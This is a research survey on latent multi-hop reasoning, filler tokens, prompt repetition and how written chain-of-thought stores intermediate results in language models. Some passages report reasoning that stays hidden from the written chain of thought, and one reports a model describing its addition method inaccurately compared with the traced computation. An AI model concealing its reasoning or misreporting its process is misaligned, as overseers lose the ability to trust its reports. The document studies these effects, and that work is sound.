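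A model could avoid the problem by storing each fact twice, once in early layers and once in late ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, investigated why ordinary training often doesn't produce this. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some as parts of two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model. When only the first fact was missing from other two-hop questions, the model still learned to answer, but took longer.

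When the prompt asks for a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only turn it into an output token. Zhang and colleagues found that for these prompts, one linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the state after layer 5. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to combine the middle fact with a relation such as "spouse". Training on single facts therefore teaches the upper layers only how to output an answer, not how to look one up.

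Two experiments confirmed this. Training the upper layers directly on the missing facts, as hidden states instead of words, greatly improved accuracy on the questions the model had gotten wrong. Sharing weights between the bottom four and top four layers also greatly improved accuracy on those questions, because facts stored in the bottom layers were then available in the top ones too.

The number of facts a model has learned may also affect how early they become available. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies and measured how much a probe could read about each person at every layer. In ordinary transformers that had learned 20,000 biographies, the probe reached half of its final score 65% of the way through the layers. With 100,000 biographies, it reached half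 92% of the way through. If a middle fact appeared that late, hardly any layers would be left for another lookup. Large language models seem to have more layers left, since the middle fact appears about a third of the way through Llama 3 70B.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because it has probably seen her name and that country together many times, or because it is guessing a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

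Biran and colleagues used a simpler filter. They deleted part of each question, leaving "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if the model still answered correctly. This removes questions the model can answer from a popular guess or a strong association, but it could still have memorized the answer to a complete question.

Invented facts provide a stricter test, because no earlier text can link the first item to the last. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports the results of training existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason. A real fact has appeared in many contexts during training, so later layers may have learned to look it up, while the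 model has seen an invented fact only on its own. This would explain the successes in which the real fact comes second.

These failures could make models look worse than they are on facts they know well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, therefore used real facts but joined them in ways that few texts would, usually through a number. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains few of the errors.

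Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 17% and 5%. Adding meaningless filler text after the question raised Gemini's scores to 60% and 34%. GPT-4, a much older model, reached only 9.7% and 3.9% at best. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning or a similar problem greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

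These were the best results at the start of 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which runs some of its layers more than once, can answer some questions with four or five hops.

Another of Greenblatt's tests separates the number of facts from the number of sequential steps. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. The model can recall both numbers in parallel. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The harder question adds only one lookup, from a number to an element, but that lookup cannot begin until the sum is ready.

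### How rarely pretraining produces the skill

Companies publish little about how they train their models, so we cannot tell from scores like these where the ability comes from. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of general text. One test was a very simple two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, in sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987". It then links three more people to the first three by birth year; for example, Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

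Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. But every model scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly.

The prompt contains all the facts, so facts stored in the wrong layer cannot explain these failures. The model only has to go from Bob to Ann and from Ann to 1987, which is the same kind of task as k-hop lookup. Much smaller transformers learned up to 16 hops when Sanford and colleagues trained them specifically for it. The architecture therefore allows the computation, but models barely learn it from a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, before the model has acquired most of its knowledge.

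Larger models with further training do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year, and repeated the question and tables several times. The model then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It could find each item by matching text, which attention can do in many layers. The original questions were probably hard for Opus 4.5 because it had to retrieve a fact from its weights at each step, not just because they took several steps.

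### Answers that appear too early

The evidence for the step-by-step account comes mostly from two-hop questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops in two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They looked for each fact at the end of the question's subject, where the chain begins, and at the last position in the prompt.

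If the model found one fact after another, the answer should appear last. On two-hop questions, it did. In Llama 3 8B, the middle fact became readable at the subject around layer 4.6, and the answer at the last position around layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, however, the answer became readable at the last position around layer 4.2, before the first middle fact did at the subject, around layer 5.6. At the last position, facts later in the chain appeared in earlier layers. GPT-J showed the same reversed order at the last position, but its answer still appeared later than the first middle fact did at the subject.

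Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts that fit the wording of the question, possibly including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. A model can recall a plausible answer without the whole chain, because the last few words of a question narrow down what kind of thing it asks for. If they are right, the step-by-step sequence in two-hop questions is only the most likely of several routes to an answer.

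This undermines the older account only to the extent that the model uses the early answer. Liu and colleagues disrupted hidden states in early layers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the last few positions had a larger effect than disrupting the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disrupting the last positions had a much smaller effect than disrupting the subject. An early guess therefore seems to matter most in models that are bad at following the chain.

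Shortcuts may also account for some of the early answers. Liu and colleagues analysed questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and in each part, but this doesn't rule out that the model had also memorized a link between the subject and the answer, which would make the answer readable early. An early answer does not mean that the model skipped the other steps, since the Dallas example contained both a shortcut and a route through Texas.

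Interventions on the middle fact remain the best evidence for real chaining. In a small looped transformer, Massoli and colleagues replaced the part of a hidden state that encoded a middle fact, and the later facts and the answer changed to match. As a control, they inserted the same middle fact, taken from a question that reached it by a different relation. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so it was using the identity of the middle fact and not a trace of the relation that led to it.

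### Addition along parallel paths

A model can also compute intermediate results in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", it computes the approximate size of the sum and its last digit at the same time. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and produces an estimate near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. It contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which works like an entry in a memorized addition table and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

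Unlike the method taught in school, this one doesn't require the model to carry a digit from one column to the next before finishing. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. Its explanation matched what people usually write about addition rather than the computation the researchers had traced.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same mechanism for sums in very different contexts, although it must first work out from the context which numbers to add.

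The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward saying "9", but they also feed into features for multiplying 9 by 3. Other features respond to the form of the expression and favour the multiplication, so the model answers 27. As with Texas, the model computes the 9 internally and doesn't write it out.

### Shell games in trained models

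A model could solve the shell game by following the ball from one swap to the next, as it follows Dallas to Texas to Austin, or by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues at MIT tested which method models learn. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects without writing anything else.

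If a model followed the rearrangements one at a time, probes could read the correct order from the hidden states at one more position in the sequence with each layer. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements, the number of such positions would double with each layer. The probing results roughly matched the doubling pattern.

Interventions led to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states over part of the text to see which positions still affected the answer. In deeper layers, positions at the beginning no longer affected it, because their information had already moved to later positions. The number of these early positions grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model simulated the rearrangements step by step.

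Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it. Some models first worked out whether the final order was even or odd, which needs only a constant number of layers because it only requires counting the odd rearrangements. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. These models then used pairwise combination to choose among the rest. They tended to do worse on long sequences than models that used pairwise combination alone, and changing only the order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned. Even with three objects, for which a constant number of steps is enough, Li and colleagues found no model that used a fully parallel method.

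With pairwise combination, the last position works with the combined effects of groups of swaps, so it never needs to contain the ball's place after two swaps or after three. A probe that looked there for the ball's successive places could miss the computation entirely. The steps of a two-hop question can't be combined as easily. To merge "state containing" and "capital of" into one step, the model would need a list that gives the right capital for every city, which is what a memorized shortcut provides.

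Li and colleagues trained small models for this one task. Most could track about as many rearrangements as they had seen in training, but accuracy fell steeply beyond that. MIT's own account, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), reports that model size made little difference and suggests that larger models would learn similar methods if trained on the task. The researchers did not yet know whether language models without this special training use pairwise combination to track the events of a story or the variables in a program, and they planned to study this next.

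## What extra positions add when nothing useful is written on them

The trained shell-game models used the positions of the prompt as workspace for building up combined effects. A prompt can provide more workspace with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. These tokens, which some papers call pause tokens, are the same for every question, so their text carries no information about the answer. But the network computes hidden states at each of them, and those states can depend on the question.

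### Wider layers, but no more of them

Suppose a prompt lists 12 numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero. The list contains 66 pairs. If 66 dots follow the question, the network can add a different pair at each dot, because the positions differ even though the tokens are identical. In the next layer, it can search the list at each dot for a number that cancels that pair's sum. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any of the searches succeeded. Without the dots, the network has to do all this work at the positions of the list and the answer, where each hidden state can hold only limited information.

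Dots don't help in the same way with a long chain of dependent steps, such as repeatedly squaring a number, because extra positions add no layers. The post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* (2025) compares filler to making each layer larger and written reasoning to adding layers. A commenter objected that serial depth does grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. The same logarithmic term appears in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds, where it makes little difference.

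Filler can still help with tasks that look serial. According to a reply under the same post, spreading a step's work over many positions might let a model finish it in three layers when it otherwise couldn't, leaving more layers for later steps. A model could also work out, in parallel, the second step for every possible result of the first, then keep the one that applies. This takes five cases per swap with the five cups, but could take over a million with the panel of 20 switches. For predicting consequences, filler should therefore be most useful when an action has few possible outcomes, or when the model has to check many separate effects, such as whether a move breaks any of 50 rules.

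### What the theorems allow

London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), showed that fixed-depth transformers with constant numerical precision can compute exactly the functions in AC0 if the number of filler tokens can grow polynomially with the input length n. If precision also grows with log n, they can compute exactly the functions in TC0.

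The proof assigns one pause token to every gate of a circuit and one to every wire. The position information specifies where each wire starts and ends. One transformer layer copies the values of finished gates to the wires, and the next adds up the incoming values at each new gate and computes the gate's output. Two transformer layers thus compute one layer of the circuit, however many gates it has.

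London and Kanade also proved that, at constant precision, transformers without pause tokens are strictly weaker than those with them, provided that the weights may differ for each input length. Circuits whose size is at most some fixed power of the input length n can simulate transformers without pause tokens, but some functions in AC0 need larger circuits. They could not prove a similar gap at logarithmic precision because no known lower bounds for TC0 are strong enough.

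Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC0 by a different route, using a single set of weights for all lengths. They express each problem as a logical formula. "There are three numbers in the list that add up to zero" has three variables, so a list of n numbers gives n³ possible choices, and each padding token evaluates the formula for one of them. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that the type of attention and the width of the network don't affect these results, as long as each hidden state has enough bits to tell the positions apart. Precision and depth do affect them. If the network also repeats a block of layers more often on longer inputs, it can go beyond TC0. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as extra workspace and repetition as extra sequential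 depth.

So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of dots would let a fixed-depth transformer solve the five-cup game at every length. The theorems also allow far more filler than anyone uses, since n² filler tokens would be a million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

### Early failures and a trained success

The first tests on commercial models found no benefit from extra positions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of "...", up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had produced for that question. The dots did not help, so the experiment gave no evidence that part of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation rather than from the words. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reports the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

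Attention can fill the hidden states at filler tokens with information from the question, so these states can describe the task and store work in progress even though the filler text is fixed. A comment on the 2023 post argued that filler could never help because a fixed text can do neither, but that argument leaves out the hidden states.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use extra positions filled with dots. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a harder version of the three-number problem, in which each item is a group of digits and the digits in each position must add up to zero modulo 10. With six items, the model learned the task with or without dots. With twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, close to guessing, even though the versions without dots trained for five times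 as many rounds.

The model needed a special kind of training data to learn to use the dots. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order, so that no written step depended on an earlier one. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. They also tried written examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as human reasoning usually does, and in eight of nine runs the model did not learn to use the dots. They concluded that language models would benefit from filler only if they happened to learn parallel methods from ordinary text.

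### Large models that use filler without special training

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many newer models do benefit from extra tokens. He collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with the word "Answer:" so they couldn't write out any reasoning first. He then added either a count from 1 to 300 or extra copies of the problem.

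| Model | Problem once | With count to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Every condition used the same problems, so the gain of Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷ for filler). Counting to 30 was enough for most of the gain, bringing Opus 4.5 to 49.0%. Counting to 3,000 brought it to 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 1,000 did. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, accuracy rose more, from 46.8% to 58.7% with a count to 100 and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem. The gains on competition problems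 may come entirely from better arithmetic, but Greenblatt's results don't show whether they do.

The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, well over a year before anyone reported the ability. Nobody knows how these models acquired it without the kind of examples that Pfau and colleagues needed.

### Does the model need the tokens or only the hint?

Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". A commenter suggested that this might merely signal that a correct answer matters, so Greenblatt kept the sentence but left out the filler. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost the same as its original 45.2%. It scored 50.4% with the filler but no explanation, and 51.1% when Greenblatt called the filler a distraction. For this model, the gain depends on the filler tokens rather than on how the prompt describes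 them.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared filler placed before and after the question. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. The larger gain from filler after the question is what one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem, because the causal mask prevents hidden states before the question from depending on it.

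However, one result from Baherwani and colleagues does not fit that explanation. When Qwen3-235B had to multiply without any solved examples, filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, which prevented any work on the question at those positions. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the answer position distributes its attention. A small gain from filler therefore does not by itself show hidden reasoning.

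The kind of filler can also change a model's behaviour. Using a list of animals as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to improve by 30 points on arithmetic, but researchers could not force it to answer immediately, and it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, and the rest may come mostly from easier problems.

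### Reading the problem a second time

Repeating a problem also adds positions, but it lets the network process the early parts again with information from later ones, which the causal mask blocks on the first pass. Suppose a prompt lists a hundred swaps and only then gives the ball's starting cup. While the network processes the swaps, it has no information about where the ball started. If the prompt repeats the whole game, the second copy of each swap comes after the starting cup, so the hidden states there can track the ball.

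In a similar test by Pfau and colleagues, a model had to count the pairs that add up to zero in a list of disguised numbers, and only the last token of the prompt revealed how to undo the disguise. The model reached 78.7% when it answered immediately and 93.6% when the list was repeated, with dots in between. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a transformer with L layers and a causal mask can imitate one without a mask if L blocks of padding follow the input, each as long as the input. Each block attends to the block before it, so each layer of the imitation has access to the whole text.

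London and Kanade's experiments suggest that the mask explains only part of the benefit of extra positions. They trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits with the mask but stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits without it. The model did even better with both the mask and pause tokens. As in Pfau and colleagues' work, training succeeded only with additional labels for the intermediate steps of the computation.

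Results from repeating the prompt have also changed over time. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question made no difference on three sets of factual questions. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that repeating the whole prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and made none worse. Those models had reasoning mode off but could still write some text before answering, so Greenblatt's results are better evidence of what happens without written steps. In his tests, Qwen3 235B gained four points from repetition and only one from counting, while Opus 4.5 gained equally from both. Weaker models may need a second copy of the text itself, while stronger ones can bring the information to unrelated tokens.

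### What the hidden states at the dots contain

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they processed filler. One task was to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. Another task was to solve a chain of equations with invented variable names, in which one value leads to the next. Filler raised accuracy on that task from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2.

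Filler changed the path information took through DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention at layer 40 to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler positions, which attended to the question and to each other.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the filler positions held. This method converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into token probabilities, using the step the model normally applies only to the last hidden state. When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, one number was most readable at the first few dots and the other at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

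The two recalls do not depend on each other, so in principle one position could hold both. Without filler, the two numbers were only weakly readable with the logit lens at the end of the question and at the answer, and were not clearly separated. Extra positions may therefore help partly because it is hard to keep several values apart in a single hidden state, although the numbers could also be present in a form the logit lens misses.

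The chain of equations is a better test of whether filler adds steps in sequence. In DeepSeek V3, early intermediate values appeared in lower layers and late ones in higher layers, both with 25 dots and in a single position without them. The dots spread this computation across positions. When the model wrote its reasoning down instead, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. The dots nearly doubled accuracy on this serial task without any sign of a longer sequence of steps, which fits the suggestion that extra positions make the individual steps easier.

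Brauer and colleagues also checked whether the model uses what the dots contain. They took two questions that added the same number to different facts and copied the stored keys and values at the dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question they copied from rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the task with two facts, copying just the 12 positions where one of the numbers was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all of them, and the other 41 had little influence.

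Finally, they tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers, subtracted what was typical of all questions, and added up the scores. They then gave another language model the 50 highest-scoring tokens, without the question or answer, and had it guess what the computation was about. Its top two guesses contained the right values in 82–94% of cases, compared with 35–85% for the two highest-scoring tokens.

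Part of this success came from context. The list for tungsten and carbon may contain element names as well as numbers, and when Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers, recovery for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%. They also scored only questions the models had answered correctly, and chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. A predicted situation with many parts would be harder to read this way. The method also requires access to hidden states, which outsiders do not have for Claude, Gemini or GPT models.

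### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tests filler on Astra, a much stronger, looped model. The competition problems appear to be nearly the same as Greenblatt's. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points after counting to various numbers.

| Task | No filler | To 10 | To 100 | To 500 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
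| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Multi-step lookup | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal reasoning | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Numeric scheming | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

On competition mathematics, Astra's gain at 500 is about twice that of Opus 4.5, even though Astra had fewer unsolved problems left. The test did not include a prompt that promised filler and left it out, so the promise itself might have helped. But the gain grew from 2 to 12 points as the count got longer, which a hint alone would not explain well. Extra depth had evidently not removed the need for extra positions on these problems. The gain was small but clear on Hash, which the evaluators list among the tasks that require serial reasoning.

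Astra already solved nearly every lookup and causal reasoning question, so those tasks could not show a benefit. On the 106 numeric scheming questions, the loss was largest with the shortest filler and no longer distinguishable from zero at length 500. If the filler had taken up capacity the model needed, we would expect longer filler to do more harm, so the added text may instead have changed how the model interpreted the questions.

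## How written reasoning stores intermediate results

Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but a result that first appears in a late layer still has only a few layers above it. If the model writes that result down, all its layers can then use it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) compares written results to program variables, which hold a value until a later step uses it.

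### Multiplying 47 by 86

Suppose a model with 32 layers is working out 47 × 86 and has just written "47 × 80 =". At the equals sign, attention brings in the two numbers, later layers multiply them, and by layer 26, say, the hidden state encodes 3,760. The six remaining layers can turn this number into a token, but may be too few to add another product to it. The program samples "3,760" (which takes more than one token in many models), appends it and runs the network again. The number now enters at layer 1, and all 32 layers can use it. The model writes 47 × 6 = 282 in the same way. After that, it only has to add two numbers from the text: 3,760 + 282 = 4,042.

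To see what each written number saves, we can draw school multiplication as a graph that links each step to the results it needs. Dziri, Lu and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), drew such graphs for several tasks and called the length of the longest path the reasoning depth. For 47 × 86, the longest path has nine operations:

7 × 6 = 42 → carry 4 → 24 + 4 = 28 → keep 8 → 6 + 8 = 14 → carry 1 → 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 → carry 1 → 3 + 1 = 4

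The final 4 is the first digit of 4,042. Once the text contains 3,760, later passes don't have to compute 47 × 80, but the longest path still has nine operations because it runs through 47 × 6. Once the text also contains 282, only the five operations of the final addition remain. They form a sequence because a carry from the tens column affects the first digit, which the model has to write first. If the model added the columns from right to left and wrote down each carry, every pass would have even less to do.

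A network doesn't have to use the school method. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along parallel paths, and Claude Opus 4.5 can usually multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. The graph shows which results depend on which others, but not how many layers a particular model needs.

Zhu and colleagues measured which layers a result appears in for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. They trained it to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, storing intermediate values as it went. Probes could not recover the next value from the early layers, but their accuracy rose steeply around layer 20. A second step that needed as many layers would not have fitted into the remaining eight.

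### What a token can carry and what later positions can read

A written token can carry only about 17 bits, far less than a hidden state, but that is often enough for arithmetic. Any whole number below 4,096, such as 3,760, fits in 12 bits. But the settings of 20 on-off switches take 20 bits, which is too many for one token. To record a situation with many independent parts, a model needs several tokens or must leave some parts out.

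Later positions can also attend to the hidden states computed at earlier tokens. At the token "3,760", these might encode that the number is a partial product and that 47 × 6 comes next. In an ordinary transformer, this gives the model more information but no more serial depth, because a result can return to layer 1 only as a written token.

A model can also do only a limited amount of work between one stored value and the next. Zhu and colleagues had their model store 9 values for a grid of 25 cells instead of one value per cell, so it had to do up to three times as many comparisons and additions between stored values. In this test, the model stored each value as a special vector instead of digits. Accuracy hardly changed for values of one or two digits but fell to almost zero for larger ones. A model that skips too many intermediate results can therefore fail even if each result would fit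 into the space available.

### Changing a number and watching the answer

A model may write down a correct intermediate result and then not use it. Researchers can test for this by changing the result and checking whether the answer changes to match.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on written long multiplication, including every digit and carry. With these steps, the model was almost always right. Without them, it began to struggle with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. A model trained on only the numbers and symbols in the reasoning, without the words, did just as well.

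They then changed one number in the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For instance, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8,493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471, as the new carry implies, instead of 59,451. Of 9,999 such changes to multiplications of four-digit numbers, 7,383 led to the final answer that the new value implied. Shortcuts caused about half of the failures. For example, when the model multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, it copied the 7,967 and ignored a changed carry, even though it had written out all the digits.

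This model had learned one fixed procedure, so it may depend on its written steps more than a general-purpose model does. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on general models, using questions that each model had first answered correctly with written reasoning. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, changing a number or an operation in the written reasoning led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems and 64.5% on harder problems of pure arithmetic. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were about 12% and 78%. Changing a number by one had almost the same effect as more than doubling it.

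On easy problems, the model can usually recompute the right number from the question. It may still use a correct written result to save work, and recompute the number only if the written one conflicts with the question. The low rate for word problems therefore shows that the model could do without the written step, but not that the step had no effect in the original run.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes a flaw in other tests of this kind. These tests give the model a complete chain of reasoning with some steps altered and then ask for the answer, which the model may copy from the last line. When Garcia altered the last third of such chains, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. After Garcia removed only the sentence that stated the answer, the same kind of alteration lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, several models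 with about 7 billion parameters were almost never right. The effect shrinks as models get larger, and a 32-billion-parameter model copied the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

Jia and Mu, like Zhu and colleagues, avoid most of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step. Some of Jia and Mu's other alterations insert a confident statement of a wrong answer, but the contrast between 3.9% and 64.5% does not rely on them.

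### Leaving a sentence out

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested how a model's final answers change when it writes a different sentence at a given point in its reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence in its reasoning, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those in the second set.

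Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the largest effect, while calculations had less. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations first. Both results make sense, because the final answer needs the calculation, but a model that already has a plan will probably do the calculation anyway. If researchers remove the calculation and let the model continue, it writes a similar one.

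In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model began to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. That sentence contained no new result, and the model still answered incorrectly if forced to answer at that point. Written reasoning can thus store decisions about what to work out next as well as results. In a shell game, the decision to follow the ball one swap at a time could matter more than any single position the model writes down.

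Many reasoning texts also repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step rarely affects the answer, and attributes this to redundancy. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a clear case when Olmo 3 7B, an open model, added multi-digit numbers. Blocking attention to a line that used a carry changed the digit in that column hardly more often than blocking a random line. But the line before often states the same carry, and blocking both lines changed the digit significantly more often than blocking two random lines. Other digits also changed, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so losing the carry may not explain the whole effect. Even so, the experiment shows that a step can look unnecessary just because the text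 repeats its information.

### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model may also keep reasoning after its answer has stopped changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer each time. They excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In most of the remaining cases, the model's confidence rose sharply at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the sentence with the next largest effect.

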